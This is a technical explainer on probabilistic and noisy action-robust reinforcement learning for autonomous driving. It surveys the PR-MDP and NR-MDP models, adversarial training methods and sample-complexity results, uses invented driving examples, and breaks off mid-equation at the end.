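# Probabilistic and noisy action robustness in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

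## How a driving policy's commands fail to be carried out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, shifting its behaviour towards actions that bring higher numerical rewards. In autonomous driving, it produces a driving policy, a rule that turns what the car senses into commands to steer, accelerate or brake. Developers usually train such policies in simulators, where the simulated car tends to do exactly what the policy commands. But in a real car, brakes respond late, steering motors are imprecise, and an occasional fault throws a single command far off. A policy has *action robustness* if its performance stays acceptable when the car executes a different action from the one the policy chose.

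In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) proposed two models of the mismatch between the action a policy chooses and the action carried out. Both are variants of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a problem that involves a sequence of decisions. In the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), another action occasionally replaces the chosen one, while in the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), a limited disturbance alters every action. Their experiments used simulated robots that hop, walk and balance, not cars, although they cite autonomous vehicles as one motivation for the work.

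### From command to road

A driving policy receives an observation, such as the car's speed, its offset from the lane centre, the curvature of the road and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and outputs a command. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses almost exactly these inputs for a policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and the policy outputs a single steering value between −1 and 1. The planners that Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Shift & Drift* output an acceleration and a steering rate, while the racing policy in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) outputs a target steering value and a target speed. A target speed leaves more for downstream systems to work out than a throttle setting does, so policies differ in how directly their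 actions control the car.

The command then goes to the low-level controller, a fast feedback loop that converts it into motor current or brake pressure, and then to the actuators, which turn the wheels and press the brake pads. Both have limits. A steering motor has a maximum speed, which alone can disrupt learning. In its review of earlier work, *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a policy for a simulated Formula Student racing car that failed to learn at all when the steering was limited to 90 degrees per second.

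Actuators also lag. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) notes that most reinforcement learning models of driving apply steering and acceleration instantly. Its own model of a human driver closes only a fraction $1/w$ of the gap between actual and desired acceleration at each step. With $w = 4$ (a value chosen here for illustration), a driver who starts at zero acceleration and wants 2 m/s² reaches 0.5 m/s² after one step, 0.88 after two and 1.16 after three.

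Last, the tyres turn wheel angle and torque into motion, and they may do so differently from the simulator. On ice, for example, the car can run wide even when the steering motor carries out the policy's command exactly. *At the Limit* (2026) applies disturbances to tyre forces, tyre stiffness and road friction in its drifting experiments.

*Sideslip-Conditioned Drift Trajectory Planning with Flow Matching and Control Barrier Functions* (2026) measures how closely a learned drifting system in a simulator achieves a requested sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it travels. For a requested peak of 20°, the median plan reached 19.7°, the reference trajectory as executed reached 18.1°, and the car itself reached 16.4°. For a request of 45°, they reached 44.8°, 43.2° and 44.6°. The error in the last stage therefore varied in both size and direction. The car fell 1.7°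 short of the executed reference in the first case and exceeded it by 1.4° in the second, which offset most of the 1.6° lost in the stage before.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks for robust reinforcement learning, identifies three places where disturbance can enter: the observation before the policy receives it, the action after the policy chooses it, and the environment that responds to the action. Action robustness deals directly with altered actions. A sensor that misreports the lane position is a different problem, because the car may carry out a mistaken command perfectly. The distinction between an altered action and a changed environment is less clear. A heavily loaded car that accelerates too slowly moves much as a light one would under a weaker command, and the probabilistic and noisy action models rely heavily on that similarity.

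### What training optimises

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning is easiest to learn from an example, here a car approaching a bend with a ditch along the inside edge. The definitions follow the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024).

The *state* $s$ consists of the car's position in the lane, its speed and heading, and the shape of the road at one moment. The *action* $a$ is the command issued in that state. After each action the car receives a *reward* $r$, here −1 for every step spent in the bend, to discourage slow driving, and −100 for landing in the ditch. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions per second, a reward ten seconds away carries about 37 per cent of its full weight. The *policy* $\pi$ gives the action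 for each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy draws the action at random from a distribution that depends on the state.

The *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the car can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total if the car takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

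$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(s')\,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over whatever chance is involved. Many methods learn $Q$ from experience and then pick the action with the highest value.

The formula hides an assumption. The $a$ in $Q(s,a)$ is at once the action the policy picks and the action the car performs. Suppose a tight line along the ditch takes 10 steps and a wide line takes 12. With perfect execution and no discounting, the tight line scores −10 and the wide one −12, and training settles on the tight line. It has no reason to do otherwise, since the ditch costs nothing to a car that never enters it. Now let one command in a hundred come out as a swerve towards the inside. On the tight line any swerve ends in the ditch, which happens in about 9.6 per cent of passes, and the expected score falls to roughly −19.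 On the wide line a single swerve uses up only spare road, so the score stays close to −12. The preference flips at about one bad command in five hundred. (The numbers are invented and the arithmetic ignores two swerves in a row.)

*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect in a grid world, a toy environment of square cells, where a robot has to cross a field of puddles. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and each puddle a penalty of 100. The method assumes a probability $\alpha$ that something else takes control at the next step and chooses the worst possible action. With $\alpha$ at zero, it reduces to ordinary Q-learning, the textbook method for estimating action values, and the path runs close to the puddles. As $\alpha$ rises, the path becomes longer and safer. Even at $\alpha = 0.001$, the robot switches to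 a route that is as short as the ordinary one but farther from the puddles. Ordinary Q-learning does not favor this safer route because its objective scores the two equally.

How much disturbed actions harm an ordinary policy depends on the task, and a task where the fastest line runs beside a ditch is unfavourable. In the experiments in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), all the agents tested, both ordinary and robust, coped to some extent with disturbed actions and had more trouble with disturbed observations and dynamics. The purpose-built robust methods were not consistently much better. However, *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) uses a simple control problem to show that an agent with an incomplete view of the state can learn a controller with very little tolerance for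 error. It proposes randomly perturbing the system's input during training as a remedy.

### Rare and large, constant and small

A driving policy's commands can fail in two ways. The car may carry out nearly every command exactly but occasionally do something else entirely, such as when something shoves it from the side or a brake momentarily fails. Or it may carry out every command slightly inaccurately, for example because the steering actuator is a little imprecise or because carrying four passengers makes the car slower to respond.

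Tessler and colleagues link the PR-MDP to abrupt interruptions, such as a push, and the NR-MDP to a constant interfering force. They count extra weight as a constant force because a heavier robot behaves as if something were pushing against its movements. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure as reasons why a robot's executed action differs from the chosen one, and these do not all follow one pattern.

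In the bend, the two kinds of disturbance require different responses from the policy. Whether the car survives a one-off swerve depends on how much road is left when it happens, so the policy has to leave room on every pass, including the many with no swerve. If the car is pulled steadily towards the ditch, spare room only delays the accident. The policy then needs corrections that outweigh the pull, which it can make at every step. Both models are based on this division between one-off and steady disturbances, though real faults may not fit it. A brake that has failed, for example, may well stay failed.

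### Planning for the worst possible world

Robustness in reinforcement learning has an older form. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single simulated world with a set of possible worlds, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy whose worst result across the set is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $P$ is one complete description of how the car responds to its commands, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of descriptions the designer considers possible. Tessler and colleagues give the range of a vehicle's mass as an example. The formula can be read from left to right: the designer chooses a policy, and the car then has whichever mass in the range is worst for that policy. The policy's score is the reward it earns with that mass, so a policy that drives well in an empty car but badly in a full one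 gets a low score.

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is hard to specify. Mass is easy enough to include, but traction, tyre pressure, humidity and road surface also vary, as do many other factors that nobody thought to list. Tessler and colleagues object that it is unclear where these sets should come from and whether the theory, which was worked out for small tables of states and for linear approximations, extends to neural networks.

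*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) avoids listing the differences between simulator and reality individually by treating them all as extra forces on the body. High friction, for instance, becomes a force at the points of contact that opposes the motion. The method trains a second agent, the *adversary*, to apply the most damaging forces it can find. The main agent and the adversary take turns training, each improving while the other stays fixed. Since the adversary earns reward only when the main agent loses it, it learns to produce hard cases that random sampling would seldom hit. On four simulated swimming, running, hopping and walking tasks, the resulting policies earned more reward on average than ordinarily trained ones, even with no disturbance present.

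In this approach, the adversary can learn faster than the agent it opposes, and its disturbances then become so aggressive that training becomes unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) repeats this criticism from several earlier works. Tessler and colleagues objected instead that such methods need control over a simulator and lack theoretical guarantees.

Tessler and colleagues proposed moving the uncertainty into the action by giving an adversary the same controls as the agent. Pinto and colleagues had mentioned a version of this in passing, compared it to a learner and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car, and called it naive. They preferred adversaries with powers the agent lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction. Tessler and colleagues developed the shared-control idea in two forms. In the PR-MDP, the adversary takes full control with probability $\alpha$ at each step.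 In the NR-MDP, the agent and the adversary share control at every step, and $\alpha$ is the adversary's share.

Instead of building a set of models by hand, the designer chooses $\alpha$, which implicitly limits the set to models that a meddling co-driver of that strength could produce. The designer does not have to say whether the meddling represents a worn actuator, a gust or a heavy load. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) observes that researchers also use disturbed actions to represent errors in the dynamics that did not originate in the action. Tessler and colleagues concede that their approach cannot handle every worst-case disturbance. The dual-control comparison suggests that this is because an instructor with the same wheel and pedals can do nothing to the car that the learner could not have done.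 $\alpha$ also has a different meaning in each model. At ten commands a second, $\alpha = 0.1$ means that the co-driver replaces one command per second on average in the PR-MDP, but slightly alters every command in the NR-MDP.

In the NR-MDP, "noisy" means a bounded worst-case alteration, not random noise. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a command to go straight can become anything up to a tenth of full lock to either side. The adversary picks the most harmful value and can pick the same one repeatedly. Canevaro and colleagues instead add independent random errors to a planner's commands, and they distinguish their test from adversarial ones because these errors aren't chosen to do harm. Errors to the left and right are equally likely, so much of the error cancels out, but a single error can be large because the bell-shaped distribution they use has no upper limit.

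A policy that withstands a worst-case opponent may still be sensitive to random error. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added small random errors to the observations of several driving policies and measured how far their actions shifted. The actions of one policy trained to withstand adversarial perturbation occasionally shifted by more than 0.2, while those of the best policy stayed within 0.15. The test disturbed observations rather than commands, so it applies to the NR-MDP only by analogy.

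## Probabilistic robustness: the action is sometimes replaced

In the PR-MDP, the adversary takes over from the agent with probability $\alpha$ at each step. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's, the car behaves as if it followed a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

Each step is a fresh draw, so a replacement now does not make one at the next step any more likely. Tessler and colleagues score a policy by what it earns against the most harmful adversary,

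$$V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

and look for the policy with the highest score. With $\alpha$ at 0 this is an ordinary MDP, and with $\alpha$ at 1 the agent has no influence at all. The adversary is free to copy the agent's action, so the score is also a floor for every lower replacement rate. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe $\alpha$ as the highest probability with which the adversary takes control.

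Under the best policy, the values satisfy this equation:

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value when the car executes $a$ at this step, but the adversary may replace its action at any later step. In an ordinary MDP, $V(s)$ would be $\max_a Q(s,a)$.

### Why the equation splits in two

Suppose that in some state holding the lane is worth 5, braking is worth 4 and swerving is worth −20, and that $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the agent picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, the expected value is $0.9\,Q(s,a) + 0.1\,Q(s,b)$. Each choice affects only one term, so the agent's best choice is to hold the lane and the adversary's is to swerve, whatever the other does. The state is therefore worth $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 2.5$.

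In a PR-MDP, the agent gains nothing by randomising. Only one of the two actions ever reaches the car, so a mixture of the agent's actions earns the average of their values, which cannot exceed the best of them. (Holding the lane half the time and braking the other half would lower the value from 2.5 to 2.05.) An optimal policy can therefore be deterministic. In most two-player games, by contrast, the two choices decide the outcome together. A footballer has to randomise penalties, for example, because a goalkeeper who knows that every shot goes left will win. The order of moves does not matter in a PR-MDP either, because neither side could use advance knowledge of the other's choice. Mathematically, swapping the maximum over the agent's policies with the minimum over the adversary's does not change the result.

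The argument needs extending for a whole journey, because the value of an action then depends on what both sides do later. Liu and colleagues work backwards through journeys of a fixed length. At the last step, $Q$ is just the reward, and the two choices separate as above. This gives every state a definite value, which they use to solve the step before, and so on back to the start. Tessler and colleagues allow journeys without a last step. They prove that putting two different guesses for $V$ into the right-hand side of the equation gives results at most $\gamma$ times as far apart as the guesses. Only one $V$ can therefore satisfy the equation, and the policies that attain its maximum and minimum form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. Their proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that rewards and dynamics change continuously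 with the action.

The term $\alpha\min_b Q(s,b)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot counter a replacement at the moment of acting. In a single-step problem, a robust policy would act exactly like an ordinary one. $\alpha$ changes behaviour only through $V(s')$, the values of the states an action leads to, because each of those values includes the value of the worst action available there, weighted by $\alpha$. The best policy therefore keeps the car, where possible, in states where it can survive one terrible action.

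### Passing a parked lorry

The following illustration uses invented numbers and no discounting. A car comes up to a parked lorry and has to pick a line. Passing closely earns 10, but a replaced action during the close pass costs 100. Passing wide earns 9, and a replaced action there yields 0. The two passes are worth

$$V_{\text{close}} = 10(1-\alpha) - 100\alpha = 10 - 110\alpha, \qquad V_{\text{wide}} = 9(1-\alpha) + 0 = 9 - 9\alpha.$$

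| $\alpha$ | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 8.96 |
| 1% | 8.90 | 8.91 |
| 5% | 4.50 | 8.55 |

The wide line scores higher on average once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent, because it scores one point less when nothing goes wrong and 100 points more when something does.

The car chooses its line one step earlier, on the approach, where the adversary may also take over. At $\alpha$ = 5 per cent, the agent heads for the wide line and the adversary would head for the close one, so the approach has a value of 0.95 × 8.55 + 0.05 × 4.50, or about 8.35. The possible replacement on the approach lowers this value but does not affect the agent's choice, since the agent goes wide because its action might be replaced beside the lorry.

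The example treats each pass as a single step. If passing the lorry took two seconds at ten decisions a second, and a replacement at any of the 20 steps did the same damage, the break-even point would fall to about one replacement in 2,000 steps. A value of $\alpha$ is therefore hard to interpret without the step length, which is also needed to compare $\alpha$ with real fault rates.

### The set of models behind α

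Tessler and colleagues prove that the PR-MDP is a special case of the robust MDP, which plans for the worst of a set of possible worlds. Once the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ is fixed, the mixture describes a single car with peculiar dynamics: in every state, with probability $\alpha$, it ignores its command and does what $\bar\pi$ dictates. There is one such car for every possible $\bar\pi$, and together they form the uncertainty set

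$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha = \big\{(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^{\bar\pi}\big\},$$

where $P$ stands for the car's normal response to commands and $P^{\bar\pi}$ for its response when the adversary drives. The rewards mix in the same way. The best policy for the worst car in this set is also the best policy in the PR-MDP.

The set is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. This makes the model easy to compute with but limits what it can describe. For instance, it can't limit a journey to two replacements unless the state includes a count of the replacements so far.

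Methods for rectangular sets are well understood. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for a fixed policy, each update of all state values reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 updates reduce the error to 1 per cent of its initial size. But if the values are still off by up to $\epsilon$, the policy's value under the worst-case model computed from them may differ from its true worst-case value by as much as $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $198\,\epsilon$ at the same $\gamma$. An adversary derived from slightly inaccurate values can therefore be much milder than the real worst case.

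*Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) notes that, for most common uncertainty sets, each update means solving a convex optimisation problem. In a PR-MDP with finitely many actions, each update only requires finding the largest and smallest action values in each state.

A closely related model replaces the outcome instead of the action. In *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the next state follows the normal dynamics most of the time, but with a fixed probability it is the worst state in a set defined for the current state. The corresponding equation also has a unique solution for any such probability. This adversary is stronger because it picks the next state directly. In a PR-MDP, the adversary can only turn the wheel or press a pedal, and the next state still depends on chance.

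### Policy iteration against an adversary

To solve a PR-MDP whose dynamics and rewards are known, Tessler and colleagues propose *probabilistic robust policy iteration*. It starts from any adversary and repeats three steps until nothing changes:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and find the agent's best policy against it. This is an ordinary MDP, so any standard solver will do.
2. Work out the value of every state when these two policies share control.
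3. In each state, give the adversary the action with the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value.

In a general two-player game, step 3 would require solving a small max-min problem in every state. Here the agent's part of the equation doesn't depend on the adversary's action, so a plain minimum is enough.

In the lorry example with $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, suppose the adversary starts by driving exactly as an ordinary policy would. The agent passes close to the lorry, and the approach is worth 10. The adversary then learns to swerve beside the lorry and to spoil the wide pass. On the approach it heads for the wide line, which looks worse at that point. In the second round the agent switches to the wide line, and the approach is worth 8.55. The adversary responds by heading for the close line, which lowers the value to 8.35, and neither side changes its policy again.

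The values in this example only fall, and Tessler and colleagues prove that they never rise in general and that they approach the true robust value from above. If a developer stops the procedure early, the current score therefore overstates how well the policy would do against the real worst case, because the adversary is still too weak.

The soft version changes step 3. The method finds the same harmful policy $\bar\pi'$ but moves the adversary only a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it:

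$$\bar\pi_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k + \eta\,\bar\pi'.$$

Tessler and colleagues derive this update from the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the adversary's policy lowers the value fastest. They prove that the valid policy lying furthest in that direction is the one that step 3 would have picked anyway. With $\eta = 1$ the soft version therefore turns back into the original. The error shrinks in every round according to

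$$\|V_k - V^*\|_\infty \le (1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|V_{k-1} - V^*\|_\infty,$$

where $V^*$ is the robust optimum and the bars denote the largest error in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the full update has a factor of 0.99, which guarantees that the error halves within 69 rounds. With $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is 0.999, and the guarantee stretches to 693 rounds.

Smaller steps slow progress, but they should suffer less from errors in the estimated values. Tessler and colleagues call this reasonable to assume, by analogy with a similar method for ordinary MDPs, but leave the analysis to future work. They also warn that a small change in the adversary can completely change the agent's best reply. In the lorry example with $\eta = 0.1$, the adversary swerves in 10 per cent of its turns after one update, 19 per cent after two and 27 per cent after three. Multiplying these by an $\alpha$ of 5 per cent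 gives collision chances of 0.50, 0.95 and 1.36 per cent in a close pass. The break-even point is 0.99 per cent, so the agent keeps passing closely after the first two updates and goes wide after the third. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless base their training of neural networks on the soft version.

### Learning from failures that never happen

Liu and colleagues object that this kind of policy iteration does not suit problems in which the rewards or dynamics are unknown, since it has to solve a complete MDP in every round. Klima and colleagues reach the same equation through experience. Their method, the *κ-operator*, changes the target towards which a learner moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$:

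$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \alpha \min_{b} Q(s',b)\Big].$$

The car drives as usual and observes a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The learner looks up the highest and lowest action values for $s'$ in its table, weights them by $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ respectively, adds them, and moves its estimate for the last action part of the way towards the result. No action ever has to be replaced, so the learner can prepare for real failures from the start, even if they happen once in a million steps.

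However, the method needs a realistic value for the terrible action. In the experiments, the learner picked a random action a tenth of the time, so it could learn the value of stepping off a cliff by trying it. Nobody would permit such exploration on a real road, so the value of swerving into a lorry would have to come from a simulator.

The replacement need not be the worst action either. The general operator takes a list of possible controllers and the probability that each is in charge, which may vary by state. One of these controllers might represent a random failure. Suppose one replaced action in ten does the damage in the lorry example and the other nine do no harm. The wide line would then be the better choice only above an $\alpha$ of about 10 per cent, so the worst-case assumption makes the driver roughly ten times as cautious as this random fault would justify.

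Klima and colleagues build two learners on the operator. Q(κ) extends Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take its best action from the next step on. Expected SARSA(κ) extends Expected SARSA, which averages over the actions the agent actually takes, including random exploration. With $\alpha$ held fixed, both converge to the robust action values. If $\alpha$ shrinks to zero during learning, they converge to the ordinary action values, provided that exploration in Expected SARSA(κ) also fades away. Both results hold under the usual assumptions of finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

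The proof for fixed $\alpha$ relies on the fact that if no entry in a table changes by more than some amount, neither its maximum nor its minimum does. The same holds for any weighted average of the two. Discounting by $\gamma$ then makes the errors shrink. That step requires $\gamma$ below 1, whereas the experiments use $\gamma = 1$ and rely on every episode ending. For Expected SARSA(κ), the proof also assumes a constant exploration rate. Whether the method still converges to the robust values when exploration decreases to zero is an open question.

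The experiments use the puddle world, where two agents jointly steer one robot, and cliff walking, a grid in which every move gives a reward of −1 and a step off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. During training, the chosen action was either always carried out, replaced by a random action 10 per cent of the time, or replaced by the worst action 10 per cent of the time. Over the first 100 episodes, the κ-methods earned more reward than their conventional counterparts, especially when training included worst-case actions. After 100,000 episodes they beat Q-learning and SARSA but were only "at least as good" as Expected SARSA.

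Expected SARSA may do so well without any explicit robustness method because its averages include exploratory actions. An agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, and accounts for this, is already preparing for random replacements at that rate. Klima and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that an older convergence proof for constant exploration can also serve as a model of random failures.

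Klima and colleagues also trained the learners without any disturbance, then tested them with worst-case action replacements at probabilities between 0.001 and 0.2 per step. In the puddle world, Q(κ) performed best over the whole range. In the cliff world, it lost its lead in parts of the range, which they attribute to the grid's few safe routes. When they trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ and tested at other rates, the κ-methods still performed best in most cases, so a rough estimate of $\alpha$ can be good enough, at least in small grids.

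Performance can still suffer when the assumed probability is wrong. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the real execution probability differs from the one the planner assumes. Planners with a small allowance for error did better when the real probability matched or exceeded the assumed one, but their success rate fell sharply under less favourable conditions. Planners with a large allowance performed more consistently.

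### How much experience a robust policy needs

Convergence proofs do not show how long learning takes. Liu and colleagues answer that question with *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates* (ARRLC), a method for episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Unlike the κ-operator, ARRLC carries out the action replacements in a simulator.

For every state and action, ARRLC keeps two estimates of the action value, one deliberately too high and one deliberately too low. At each step, the agent selects the action with the highest high estimate, and the adversary selects the one with the lowest low estimate. The simulated car executes the agent's choice with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's with probability $\alpha$. A rarely tried action has a wide gap between its two estimates, so the agent tends to select it for its high estimate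 and the adversary for its low one, and eventually one of them tries it.

After each episode the method works backwards from the last step. It uses the rewards and transitions observed so far, adds a margin to the high estimates and subtracts it from the low ones. The margin shrinks as the visits to that state and action add up. It then mixes the values of the two candidates in the proportion $1-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, once with the high estimates and once with the low ones. With high probability, the results bracket everything of interest:

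$$\overline V \;\ge\; V^* \;\ge\; V^{\pi} \;\ge\; \underline V.$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable robust value, and $V^{\pi}$ is the robust value of the agent's current policy. The interval from $\underline V$ to $\overline V$ at the start of the journey is the *certificate*. Suppose it runs from 62 to 70 on a journey worth at most 100 (these numbers are also invented). The current policy would then earn at least 62 on average against the worst adversary, and no policy could earn more than 70. ARRLC returns the policy with the narrowest certificate it has found. The certificate covers only the simulated car and the chosen $\alpha$, so it applies on the road only as far as these match the real vehicle.

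To get within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the best robust value, ARRLC needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. An ordinary MDP is a PR-MDP with $\alpha = 0$, and learning an ordinary MDP already takes that many episodes in the hardest cases. Robustness to replacement therefore adds nothing to the order of the cost. Liu and colleagues compare this with two existing methods for general two-player games. Either would also solve the problem, but one needs $A$ times as many episodes and the other $H^2$ times as many. They also offer a variant that stores no model of the dynamics and pays for it with an extra factor of $H^2$.

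Doubling the number of steps in a journey multiplies the number of episodes needed by eight. For 1,000 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives five billion episodes. At the speed Liu and colleagues report for cliff walking, roughly five seconds per 100 episodes, these would take about eight years. The formula describes the hardest problems of a given size, and many are far easier. Still, a car's position and speed vary continuously, so any table fine enough to describe them would have a very large number of states.

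Liu and colleagues trained ARRLC with $\alpha = 0.2$ on two small tasks, cliff walking and balancing a pole on a moving cart. During testing, they varied the probability that the chosen action was replaced by either a random action or a fixed harmful one (a push of 0.5 newtons to the left, or a step towards the cliff). Overall, ARRLC earned much more reward than a similar method without the adversary, and it converged faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. Neither kind of replacement adapts to the policy under test, so these results don't show how the policy would perform against the worst-case adversary that the theory assumes.

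Later work has largely built on this model without changing it. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) presents ARRLC as the follow-up to the 2019 model, and *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies the original definition and its policy iteration to drones. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives newer convergence proofs, but for an adversary that shifts the agent's action by a limited amount at every step. The agent's and adversary's choices then combine into a single action, so the equation no longer splits into a separate part for each.

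## Noisy robustness: the action is always slightly altered

In the NR-MDP, the agent and the adversary share control of the car at every step. The agent picks an action $a$, the adversary picks an action $b$ from the same range, and the car executes the blend

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b.$$

Tessler and colleagues score policies against the most harmful adversary, as in the PR-MDP. The agent and the adversary each choose an action without seeing the other's. The adversary may know the agent's full policy, but if that policy is random, the adversary must choose $b$ before the agent samples its action.

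The model requires continuous commands, such as steering angles or brake pressures, because a blend of two actions must also be an action. It cannot be applied to a choice between changing lane to the left or to the right, because a car cannot execute a 90/10 mix of the two. The PR-MDP can handle such choices because the car always executes one whole action.

### The agent's lost authority

If steering ranges from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a command $a$ produces an action between $0.9a - 0.1$ and $0.9a + 0.1$. When the agent commands straight ahead, the error is at most 0.1. When it commands full steering in either direction, the resulting action has a magnitude between 0.8 and 1, so the error can reach 0.2, and any error reduces the steering. $\alpha$ therefore limits how far the adversary can shift the action and also reduces the agent's own share of it to $1-\alpha$.

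Additive noise shifts the agent's command without scaling it down. Schott and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that executes its chosen steering angle plus a small error. Nie and colleagues let an adversary add an error $\delta$ to the command, with each component of $\delta$ at most $\epsilon$ in size. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a full-lock command of 1 would become 0.9 in the worst case, whereas it would become 0.8 if the command were also scaled down by 10%.

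The difference hardly matters for moderate commands, because the agent can compensate by asking for 0.5 when it wants to contribute 0.45. But it can never contribute more than 0.9, so the NR-MDP amounts to additive noise with the agent's steering range cut by a tenth. A policy trained under it has to plan for weaker emergency steering and braking as well as for imprecise steering.

For a deterministic policy, the score at $\alpha = 0.1$ is also a lower bound on the score at every smaller $\alpha$, because the adversary can weaken its perturbation by mixing the agent's action into its own. This argument fails for stochastic policies, because the adversary can't mix in a randomly drawn action that it hasn't seen.

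### Why the best policy may have to be random

The PR-MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but Tessler and colleagues prove that the NR-MDP may not. Their example has a single state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. The reward is therefore highest when the executed action is −1 or 1. Similarly, a driver with a boulder straight ahead and room on both sides should steer hard, either left or right.

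If the agent always commands 1, the adversary answers with −1, so the executed action is $1-2\alpha = 0.8$ and the reward is 0.64. Always commanding −1 gives the same reward by symmetry, and any less extreme command gives a lower one. The best fixed command therefore guarantees a reward of $(1-2\alpha)^2$ for $\alpha$ up to one half. For larger $\alpha$, the adversary can cancel any command, so the guaranteed reward is zero.

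Now let the agent toss a fair coin between −1 and 1. Against any push $b$, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac12\big((1-\alpha)+\alpha b\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(-(1-\alpha)+\alpha b\big)^2=(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2.$$

A push that lowers the reward for one outcome of the toss raises it for the other, and the cross terms cancel. The remaining expression is lowest at $b=0$, so the adversary does best by not pushing at all. (The published proof prints the last term as $\alpha^2 b$, but only $\alpha^2 b^2$ gives the stated result.) The reward still falls from 1 to $(1-\alpha)^2$, or 0.81, because the agent controls only nine tenths of the action. No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary that always plays 0 keeps the executed action within 0.9 of the centre.

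The order of moves also matters if both sides must use fixed commands. An agent that commits first gets 0.64, while one that replies to the adversary's commitment gets at least 0.81. If both may randomise, the two orders give the same value. Tessler and colleagues derive this from a classical minimax theorem, so every NR-MDP that meets their conditions has a well-defined robust value.

The coin toss helps here because moderate steering is worse than either extreme. In ordinary lane keeping, moderate steering is usually best, and a graph of $Q$ against the executed action curves downwards on both sides. If $Q$ is concave in this way, replacing a random command with its average never lowers the expected value, whatever the adversary does, so a fixed command is enough for that step. Randomising can help only where part of the graph curves upwards, as it does when a car could pass an obstacle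 on either side but not drive through it.

Even there, the figure of 0.81 assumes a disturbance that cannot depend on the toss. An actuator that delivers only 80 per cent of every command breaks this assumption, because its error is always opposite to the command. The coin-tossing agent would then score no more than 0.64. The worst-case score already covers such an actuator for a deterministic policy, where the adversary can choose $b=-a$ in every state, but not for a stochastic one. This weakens the case for randomising in a real car.

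### A small game at every step

With $Q(s,u)$ as the value of executing $u$, the robust values satisfy

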